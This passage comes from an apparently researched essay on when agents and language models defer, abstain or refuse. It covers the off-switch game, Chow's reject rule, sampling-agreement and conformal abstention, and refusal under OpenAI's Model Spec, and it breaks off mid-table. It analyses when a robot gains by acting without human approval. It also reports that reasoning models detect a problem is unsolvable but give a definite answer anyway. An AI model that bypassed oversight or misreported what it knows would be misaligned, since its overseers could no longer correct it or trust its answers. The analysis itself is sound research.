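Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and one who blocks actions at random. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer one time in five, whatever the stakes, and $\sigma=10$. Waiting then gains 2.39 at $\mu=0$ and only 0.19 at $\mu=5$, and it loses 1.50 at $\mu=10$, because the human blocks too many good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At $\mu=0$, waiting is optimal however error-prone the human is, but a robot that is confident enough does better by acting alone. Their example is a self-driving car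 taking a toddler to preschool, where the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving.

The original game has no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one, so if the human would have approved the machine's plan anyway, asking only lowers the payoff by that penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and lets the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. An answer from someone who is missing important facts is imperfect information, and may not be worth the interruption.

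Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty, $\sigma$, matches what the evidence supports. A designer who wanted a more cautious machine might inflate $\sigma$ so that it asks more often. This strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain will defer so much that it is of little use. For example, an assistant would be deferring too much if it asked which of two identical copies of a file to open.

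### When to stop thinking

A person can also think for a minute and then decide whether to think for another. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out when to stop. In their model, a person receives a stream of noisy evidence about the values of two options, incurs a constant cost per unit of time, and chooses the option with the higher estimated value when they stop.

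The best time to stop depends on what the person believes at the start. Suppose the person knows that one option is better by exactly 5 but does not know which. If the evidence is still balanced after an hour, the person treats the balance as noise, because the options cannot be equal, and has as much reason to continue as at the start. The gap in the estimates that justifies stopping therefore stays the same over time.

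If the person also does not know how large the difference is, evidence that is still balanced after an hour suggests that the options are about equally good, so choosing the worse one would do little harm. Each further minute also changes the estimates less than the one before. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, the gap between the estimates required for stopping should shrink towards zero over time.

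The formula for the person's remaining uncertainty shows how this works. If the standard deviation of the belief about each option starts at $\sigma_0$ and the noise in the evidence is $\alpha$, then after time $t$ it is

$$\sigma_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_0^2+t/\alpha^2}}$$

With $\sigma_0=\alpha$, uncertainty falls to half after 3 units of time and to a tenth after 99. Suppose the standard deviation of the *difference* starts at 10 and the two estimates remain level throughout. Learning the exact difference would be worth 3.99 at the start, 1.99 after 3 units and 0.40 after 99. An early tie is a reason to keep thinking, and a late tie is a reason to pick. Employees who have spent months comparing two pension plans without finding a winner have probably learned that it hardly matters which one they take. (If they have been putting off the comparison itself, they have learned nothing of the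 kind.)

People seem to behave partly in this way. In many laboratory experiments, slower choices are less likely to be correct, even though people who think for longer have more information. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this to people deciding quickly when the evidence is clear, which tends to happen when one option is much better. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that players' moves in a board game fit a model of this type in which the values of the options are uncertain.

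Fudenberg and colleagues also expect people to take longer to choose between two houses than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because people start out less certain what a house is worth to them. This may partly explain why people put off important decisions, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Krijnen and colleagues found that people did so even when waiting had no material benefit.

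In this model, only the difference between the options matters, not how good they both are. In the film and product experiments, however, people deferred less when the average value was higher. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people would stop sooner for two good options if waiting delayed the enjoyment of whichever they chose. For example, an hour's delay is worse when choosing between two excellent dinners than between two dull ones. But they doubt that this matters in the laboratory experiments they discuss, where each decision takes a few seconds and people get their rewards at the end of the session.

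### Questions with one right answer

Several jobs, treatments or dinners can be good choices at once, but a factual question has exactly one right answer. Dellsén and Sharadin ask what Buridan's ass should believe if it knows that one bundle has more hay but has no evidence about which. It is fine for the ass to go left without a reason, but the consensus among philosophers is that it should not believe that the left bundle has more hay, or that the right one does.

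Dellsén and Sharadin argue that this contrast disappears if one compares beliefs with intentions instead of actions. The ass may go left, but it should not intend to go left any more strongly than it intends to go right. Giving an answer is also an action, so a student who thinks that two exam answers are equally likely can write one down without believing it, and should if the exam does not penalize mistakes. Whether to answer at a tie therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence.

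Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed letters, and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers only if the probability of the most likely answer is above a threshold, which depends on the costs of errors and rejections. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and silence scores 0. If the most likely answer has probability $q$, giving it scores $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, which is better than silence when $q$ is above one half. Other payoffs move the threshold:

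| Right | Wrong | Silent | Answer if the top probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (always answer) |

The probability of the second most likely answer appears nowhere in this rule. A close rival nevertheless tends to produce silence, because the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. If the runner-up is within $g$ of the best answer, then $q+(q-g)$ can be at most 1, so

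$$q\le\frac{1+g}{2}$$

When the top two answers are exactly tied, each has a probability of at most 50%. If the gap between them is 10 percentage points, the best answer has a probability of at most 55%. With a threshold of 3/4, the system always abstains when the gap is smaller than 50 points.

A system that follows Chow's rule will therefore abstain at near ties even if it never compares the two answers. Abstaining always earns the same score, while the expected score from answering falls as probability shifts from the best answer to a rival. The fixed-threshold model uses this logic to explain abstention when two answers are close, without an outside option whose value depends on the menu.

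Even an apparent violation of regularity would prove little here. Suppose a system answers only when one candidate has a probability of at least 50%. It has two candidates for the author of an anonymous poem, at 70% and 30%, and names the first. It then learns of a third possible author and assigns that poet 40%, which lowers the other two to 42% and 18%. No candidate now reaches 50%, so the system abstains. Adding an option led to abstention, as it did among the Ontario doctors, but the third poet made the first answer less likely to be correct, whereas the doctors' second drug did not make the first drug worse.

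Looking up the answer also has no special value at a tie. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, a perfect lookup gains 0.2 when the best answer has a probability of 90%, and gains 1 when two answers have 50% each. It also gains 1 when the best answer has 30% and fourteen others have 5% each, even though no other answer is close, because the system would otherwise stay silent in both cases.

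With three or more candidates, researchers can partly separate the effect of a near tie from that of a weak best answer by holding the top probability fixed. Suppose the best answer has 45% in each of two questions. The remaining candidates have 40% and 15% in the first question, while eleven candidates have 5% each in the second. Chow's rule treats the questions alike. If a near tie had an effect of its own, the first question would produce more abstention. The power logit with $p=2$ and the probabilities as intensities instead predicts more deferral on the second question (77%) than on the first (61.5%), because it responds to how widely the probability is spread.

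Two options can be nearly tied and both strong only if both can be good at once, which rules out factual questions, where only one answer can be right. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a table for tonight, and the assistant finds two restaurants that each have a 90% chance of pleasing the user. These chances can add up to more than one because the user might enjoy both places. With any threshold below 90%, the assistant books one of them, whereas under a power logit with $p=2$ and equal intensities, it defers half the time.

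Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much the user's reply would improve the choice. If the two restaurants' chances of pleasing the user are independent, and the user knows which ones they would like, asking raises the chance of a good dinner from 90% to 99%. Asking is worthwhile only if the harm from interrupting the user is less than 9% of the difference in value between a good dinner and a bad one. If the assistant knows that the user likes both restaurants equally, the reply wouldn't improve the choice. If the assistant still asked more often in that case than when one restaurant was clearly better, it would be deferring because of the tie itself, which neither a fixed threshold nor the value of information can explain.

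## Abstention by a language model that compares its own samples

A short program can make a language model abstain exactly as the power logit predicts. The program sends the model the same prompt $k$ times, keeps the responses separate, and passes on an answer only if all $k$ responses give it. Otherwise it replies "I don't know." If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, all $k$ responses give that answer with probability $p_i^k$, so the system abstains with probability

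$$1-\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

This is the power logit with an exponent of $k$ and the model's answer probabilities as the logit shares. The link is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Gerasimou, who studies people. It follows quickly if the square is read as two rounds of sampling that must agree. The assumption that the rounds are independent suits a language model better than a person, because a model writing its second response has no access to the first unless the program puts it in the prompt.

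Suppose the model has two candidate answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$, which means that the first is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the second. Two samples then disagree with probability

$$\frac{2}{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}=\frac{1}{1+\cosh\Delta}$$

where $\cosh\Delta$ is the average of $e^{\Delta}$ and $e^{-\Delta}$. At a temperature of $T$, the gap becomes $\Delta/T$. The table shows how often the two-sample system abstains:

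| Temperature | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 39% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 21% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are exact if each answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They are only approximate for longer answers, because the software applies the temperature at every token rather than to the answer as a whole.

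At a temperature of zero, a model decodes greedily, meaning it always takes the top-scoring token. Every sample is then the same, so the system never abstains, even at an exact tie. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls this kind of consistency trivial. In practice, the samples can still differ. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, sent identical requests at temperature zero to a commercial service and got conflicting answers to one of 60 arithmetic problems.

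Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts abstention at a gap of 1 by almost half, without changing the model's knowledge. Here a programmer sets the exponent, which in Gerasimou's model measures a person's hesitancy.

The hesitation therefore comes from the program around the model. With $k=1$ the formula gives zero, because there is no other response to compare it with. A chatbot user who gets one sampled response may receive an answer that was no more likely than a competing answer, with no sign that this was so. The model may itself write "I don't know" or refuse, but the program treats either as another response to compare.

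The formula holds for any model whose samples are independent, so checking it in an experiment would test the program, not how models treat close options. The formula also describes only one fixed prompt. Adding an option to the question changes the prompt, and the new answer probabilities need not keep the odds that Gerasimou's second axiom requires.

### Majority votes

Requiring all the samples to agree becomes too strict as the number of samples grows. If the best answer has a probability of 90%, ten samples are unanimous only about 35% of the time. Researchers therefore often require only a majority. This extends self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that draws ten responses at a temperature of 0.7 and abstains unless one answer gets more than five votes. A system in *Decomposed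 Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) draws seven responses and requires four to have the same meaning.

These rules look similar but treat ties very differently. The table gives the probability of abstaining under each, assuming that all the samples come from the same distribution:

| Probabilities of the answers | Both of 2 | More than 5 of 10 | At least 4 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
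| 60%, 40% | 48% | 20% | 0% |
| 90%, 10% | 18% | 0.1% | 0% |
| three at 33.3% | 67% | 77% | 48% |
| 45%, 40%, 15% | 62% | 57% | 31% |
| 45%, eleven at 5% | 77% | 74% | 61% |

When seven votes are split between two answers, one answer always gets at least four, so the four-of-seven rule never abstains at a two-way tie. The favourite is equally strong in the last two rows, but all three rules abstain less often when it has a close runner-up. Like the power logit, they depend on how widely the answers are scattered.

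### A response's probability is not its value

The stimulus intensities in the power logit represent how good the options are, while the corresponding numbers in the sampling system are how often the model writes each answer, which depends on its training.

Developers commonly train a language model with a reward $R$, a number from a grader such as a checking program or a model of human preferences. To stop the model from changing too much, they subtract a penalty: a factor $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that the best possible result gives response $y$ a probability of

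$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model's probability. The proof sets the derivative of the objective to zero for each response, which gives $\ln\pi(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)+R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

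The score gap between responses $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns both answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then $\beta=0.02$ gives $\Delta=5$, and two samples disagree only about 1% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta=1$, and the samples disagree, so the model abstains, 39% of the time. A small $\beta$ gives the reward more influence over the model's probabilities, so one answer can become much more likely than the other even when the two are nearly equally good.

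The first term can also create a tie where the rewards clearly differ. With $\beta=0.02$, a response whose reward is 0.1 lower is just as likely as the better one if the reference model was about 148 times as likely to produce it. The system would then abstain half the time, and it would be wrong to infer from its abstentions that the two answers are equally good.

Two answers with equal rewards should keep their original odds, so an even split should survive this training, but several results suggest that it often does not. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward without a penalty collapses the distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that even with the penalty, a small $\beta$ pushes a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution towards ever fewer valid outputs.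 GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the ideal distribution is itself concentrated in common settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the objective of maximizing average reward causes the collapse onto a few outcomes when many are of comparable quality.

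After training of this kind, the assistant choosing between two equally good restaurants may name the same one every time. A program that compares its samples would then find perfect agreement and book the table, whereas a person in conflict might put off the decision.

### Two wordings of one answer

In free text, unlike with multiple-choice letters, a model can word the same answer in different ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 45% of the time, "It's Paris" 45% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. A program that compares the text word for word abstains with probability $1-0.45^2-0.45^2-0.10^2$, or 59%. If it first groups the two wordings of the same answer, it abstains with probability $1-0.90^2-0.10^2$, or 18%. The red bus and the blue bus raise the same problem of duplicates, but here there is a workable test for what counts as one.

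The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts. The program samples several responses, and a second model judges whether one response implies another. Two responses go into the same group only if each implies the other, a condition that *OpenHalDet* (2026) calls bidirectional entailment. With $p_m$ as the share of responses in group $m$, the version in *HalluScan* (2026) computes

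$$H=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m$$

The entropy is zero if all the responses mean the same thing and highest if they spread evenly over many meanings. In the Paris example it is 0.95 before grouping and 0.33 after. (*OpenHalDet* weights each response by its probability, where available, instead of counting heads.)

Semantic entropy is a score, so a system that uses it to abstain also needs a cutoff. It measures much the same thing as the chance that two samples disagree, and it also does not single out near ties. It is 1.0 when three answers have probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, and 2.0 when one answer has 45% and eleven others have 5% each, although only the first case has a near tie for the top answer.

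Sampling many responses takes a lot of compute, and later work has tried to reduce the amount needed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which get a similar signal with less compute. *The Six Sigma Agent* mentions SeSE, a 2025 method that replaces the entropy formula with one from structural information theory. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) merges several responses into one by keeping what they agree on. On prompts with no factual answer, such as a request for details of an invented meeting between two historical figures, this method answered less often and hallucinated less than other ways of combining responses.

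### When the samples agree on a mistake

The original method targets confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that vary from one sample to the next. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Under any of the agreement rules, the model would have abstained.

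None of these methods can detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses in about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. The paper proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is unsure, which is roughly the opposite of what a small $\beta$ does.

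Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the problem on a larger scale. In a graduate course, 53 students drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement among samples predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

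The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the middle one. On 77% of its GPQA entries, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. When at least 80% of samples agree, two samples match at least 64% of the time, so a rule of abstaining when two samples disagree would miss most of those errors.

When Ding shuffled the options, the middle model's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. A few GPQA questions may also have the wrong official answer. In Ding's smaller check on Claude models, Opus 4.7 was similarly overconfident, with 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may differ again, and the GPT-4.1 figures are best taken as a warning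 about the method.

Agreement is more useful for some purposes than others. Sethi distinguishes between ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, withholding the doubtful ones, and replacing them with better ones. In one set of tests on a small model, agreement between reworded prompts ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5). Yet the system that used this score to decide when to try again got the same result as a single sample on every task, with more than four times as many calls. Withholding answers, as Sethi points out, can only make the remaining ones more reliable, not increase the number of correct ones.

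### Asking twice, with a way out

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, tested a rule very close to the power logit with an exponent of 2. They gave the model each multiple-choice question twice, once with four options and once with "I don't know" as a fifth. The rule keeps the first answer if the second is the same and abstains if the second differs in any way. They tried it on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

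| Method | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers plus right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| "I don't know" added, asked once | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer only if both agree | 20.1% | 29.4% |

The rule prevented about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 9 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

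Almost none of the benefit came from the models choosing "I don't know". In one test, when that option became available, the Qwen model changed 23 wrong answers, 2 of them to "I don't know" and 21 to another option. In several tests, no model ever chose it. It is plain that the models' answers were unstable and that this instability did not make them abstain. The abstention came from the program that compared the two answers.

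The match with the power logit isn't exact, because the two samples come from different prompts. The models were also small and answered without reasoning first. The gains shrank as accuracy rose. On one benchmark, the Qwen model got about 85% of the questions right and gained nothing.

### A cutoff with a guarantee

A different family of methods compares the uncertainty of a single response with a cutoff. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, show how to choose a cutoff with a guarantee. They start from perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to each token it wrote. The system answers if the score is below the cutoff and otherwise says it does not know.

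The cutoff comes from a set of calibration questions with known answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, the model gets 500 right, and the developer wants it to answer 60% of questions. The cutoff is then the score that about 600 of the 1,000 responses fall below. If 425 of the 500 right answers are among those 600, about 71% of the answers given (425 out of 600) should be right. Xu and colleagues use this calculation to derive a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right. The bound holds for new questions if they are statistically exchangeable with the calibration questions.

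An earlier method by Yadkori and colleagues (2024) instead limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. In the example that share is 17.5%, which looks better than the 29% error rate among the answers given, though both figures describe the same system. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts the rule during use instead of relying on a fixed calibration set, using feedback that is partial and may be adversarial.

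Perplexity has the wording problem described above, since a model that gives similar probabilities to "Paris" and "It's" as the next word gets a worse score even though the difference is harmless. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the score using internal signals of how much the model's stored knowledge shaped the response. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers the model gave were correct.

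This is the fixed-threshold model in another form. The rule uses the score of one response and has no term for a rival answer. A close rival can still cause abstention by lowering the response's probability, as it does under Chow's rule.

### What a single response does

Most users see one response, and no program compares samples to produce it. Whether the model abstains then depends on what it has learned to write. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It counts any response that avoids a definite answer, including a request for clarification, as abstention. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

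The models often answered questions that called for abstention. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained for reasoning abstained on 24% fewer of these questions, on average, than the models they were made from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this.

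The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Another language model judged their responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Unanswerable questions are also a poor proxy for near ties, because a model's samples can all agree on an answer to an unanswerable question. If a model always assumes that the dog weighs 20 kilograms, its samples will agree on a dose that it had no basis for giving. *I-CALM* (2026) likewise distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from those whose answer the model does not know, and near ties between facts belong in the second group.

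Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best policy under that rule, because even a wild guess might earn the point. Search tools don't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

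Combining their argument with the formula for trained probabilities shows how strongly such scoring can favour guessing. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the model cannot tell which questions it will get right, so only the average reward for guessing matters. When two answers are equally likely, that average is 0.5. With $\beta=0.02$, training then multiplies the odds of guessing over abstaining by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. For an unknown birthday, the average is only 1/365, and the odds rise by about 15%. The incentive to guess grows with the chance of being right, so it is stronger when one answer is more likely than the other. But it is already very strong when two answers are equally likely, which is where the power logit predicts that people choosing between two options will defer most.

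Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which makes $t$ the threshold in Chow's rule. At $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points. (They give 2 points for $t=0.75$, but the formula gives 3.)

Models do not always follow instructions to abstain when their confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer four-option questions only if their confidence was above a stated level. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. When told to answer only if it was over 100% confident, which is impossible, the model should have abstained every time, but it abstained more than 80% of the time with only 13 of them. The choices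 and the required confidence were the same for each paraphrase, so such differences come from the wording. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains, which also makes abstention look more like a learned habit than a fixed response to close options.

### Robots that ask which one

One early system, KnowNo, does respond to a strong runner-up. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

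A language model writes four possible plans, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability to each option's letter, A to E. The program keeps every option above a cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the person to choose. The cutoff comes from about 400 practice scenarios. For a success rate of 85%, it is set so that the correct plan's probability reached it in about 85% of them. The guarantee of that success rate assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan.

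Suppose the cutoff is 20%. If five options have probabilities of 52%, 45%, 1%, 1% and 1%, two remain and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 52%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 12%, only one remains and the robot acts. Chow's rule would treat these cases alike because the best option has the same probability in both. The power logit with $p=2$ would defer more in the second case (67% against 53%), whereas KnowNo defers only in the first, where a rival to the best option passes the cutoff.

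In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a target, asked at 72% of steps to achieve the same quality of plans. The robot completed 74% of its tasks with KnowNo and 38% without any help. These results come from PaLM 2, a 2023 model, but the method works with any model that gives probabilities. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the plans, the robot still met its target by asking more often. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same statistical approach to teams of robots.

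Asking prevents a fire when only one bowl is safe, but it is less useful when someone wants a soda and either the Coke or the Sprite on the table would do. Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by requiring only that the remaining options include at least one acceptable plan. But if the model splits its probability evenly between the two drinks, either both are above the cutoff or neither is, and the robot asks either way. It defers because of the tie, even though either drink would be acceptable.

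## Refusal on grounds of harm or policy

A language model may refuse a request even when the request is clear and the model could answer it correctly, unlike a robot that asks which bowl to heat because it can't tell which one the person wants. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre, the model should calculate it (about 4.19 cubic metres). If a user wants the same figure to be sure of buying enough explosives, the model should refuse.

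The power logit cannot produce this refusal, because the question has one correct answer and the chooser in that model always takes a lone alternative. A song's lyrics and a mayor's personal phone number also have only one correct version, and OpenAI tells its models to withhold both. Counting each way of wording the volume as a separate alternative would not explain the refusal either, since the AI system could use the same wordings for a user who never mentioned buying explosives, and it should answer that user.

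The two bomb questions differ in how bad it would be to comply, and the fixed-threshold model represents that difference. Once the user states a plan to build the bomb, complying is worth less than refusing. The refusal would end if the request were made harmless, but not if options were taken away.

A refusal is closer to what Gerasimou calls a status quo, which the chooser can compare with the other options feature by feature, than to an outside option. Gerasimou's outside option has no attributes, so there is no better or worse way of choosing none of the treatments. OpenAI, however, grades refusals by their attributes. If a user writes only that they want to shoot someone, OpenAI says a bare apology has "minor issues" and a reply that suggests talking to someone they trust is better. If a father of two asks the model to argue against his choice of candidate, a bare "I can't help with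 that" breaks OpenAI's rules, because the model could have given general arguments for the other side.

Training with a reward and a KL penalty also treats a refusal like any other response. If the ideal result of that training gives the refusing responses a total weight of $r$ and the complying ones a total weight of $c$, then

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{r}{r+c}$$

This is the fixed-threshold model with $r$ as the value of the outside option. The refusal rate doesn't depend on how $c$ is divided among the answers. With $r=1$ and $c=9$, the model refuses 10% of the time whether one answer has all of the 9 or two equally good answers have 4.5 each. The threshold varies between requests because a grader rewards refusal more when the request is dangerous. A grader could also reward refusal when two acceptable answers are close, and refusals would then depend on closeness, but harm is the usual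 reason for rewarding a refusal.

### What developers ask for when considerations conflict

OpenAI settles most conflicts between instructions by rank. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. Between instructions of the same rank, the later one replaces the earlier. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule wins because it outranks the user's request. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, the request generally wins because it outranks the policy against abuse. None of these rules depends on how closely balanced the competing considerations are.

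The one exception is that OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells the model to do nothing by default when two root-level principles conflict. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to an outside option that the model takes because of conflict. But it resembles incomplete preferences more than the power logit, since the model stops because neither principle outranks the other, and slightly strengthening the case for one would not make it outrank the other.

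The rule should also seldom apply. OpenAI describes its root rules as mostly prohibitions, and a model can obey every prohibition at once by doing nothing. Root rules can conflict only if at least one calls for action, such as the 2025 Spec's rule to try to prevent imminent harm. Suppose a user smells gas from the house next door and asks for the neighbour's private phone number. Preventing harm favours giving the number, but the root rule on privacy forbids it. Doing nothing would mean withholding the number, but the model could still help by telling the user to ring the emergency services.

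OpenAI updated the Spec on 29 October 2026 and regrouped its guidance under five values: doing what people really intend, keeping harm low, being open and truthful, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Relying more on judgment could lead models to weigh considerations of nearly equal strength more often. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the five values frequently conflict, but that the most serious prohibitions are unchanged and the ranking of instructions is fundamentally the same. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

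Mowshowitz explains that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every likely meaning if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Of these responses, only asking for clarification is deferral. All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company concedes they do not yet fully do so.

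Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the update may have widened the difference. A ranking settles many conflicts in advance, whereas a model that relies on character presumably has to weigh more of them itself. Claude may therefore face more near ties, but this does not mean it should refuse when it faces one.

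### When the user's intent is unclear

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells the model to assume the best and comply if the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer. The model should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if asked to calculate the volume of a bomb, the model would break the rules by refusing or by asking whether the user really plans to build it. OpenAI thus forbids deferral in a case where the model may rate complying and refusing about equally.

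The value of information suggests a reason. Waiting for a reply is worthwhile only if the reply depends on the truth, and an honest user and a dishonest one would probably both describe an innocent purpose. Without an informative question to ask, the model has to act on the probability of harm. Suppose that helping an honest user is worth $B$, helping a malicious one costs $H$, refusing is worth zero, and the user is malicious with probability $h$. Complying is better on average when $(1-h)B>hH$, which means

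$$h<\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If $H$ is as large as $B$, the model should comply up to a probability of 50%. If $H$ is 99 times as large, it should refuse above 1%. At exactly 1%, complying and refusing are worth the same on average.

OpenAI's rules roughly fit this pattern. The model should give the benefit of the doubt on ordinary requests, but no context justifies detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, because $H$ is enormous. If the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, the model should respond with the same care as if the user had said so.

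### Partial answers

OpenAI often prefers a partial answer to a flat refusal. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without detailed steps. For example, a model asked for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS should decline to write it but can explain in general terms how such propaganda works and how families and schools counter it. OpenAI still considers a flat refusal appropriate for malicious intent, as when someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample.

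A model can write a reply that is fairly useful and fairly safe, whereas a shopper choosing between two CD players can't take half of each. This partial answer is an alternative to complying in full or refusing, and the user can judge its content. If the compromise is good enough, the model doesn't have to choose between the other two, so decision conflict should be less common for a model than for a person who has to take one product or the other.

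### The same request, answered differently

If complying and refusing are nearly tied, a model that writes one sampled response will comply on some occasions and refuse on others. No third outcome becomes more likely at the tie. The table compares ordinary sampling with a power logit ($p=2$) whose two alternatives are complying and refusing.

| Weight of complying to refusing | Ordinary sampling: refuses | Power logit: complies | Power logit: refuses | Power logit: does neither |
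|---|---|---|---|---|
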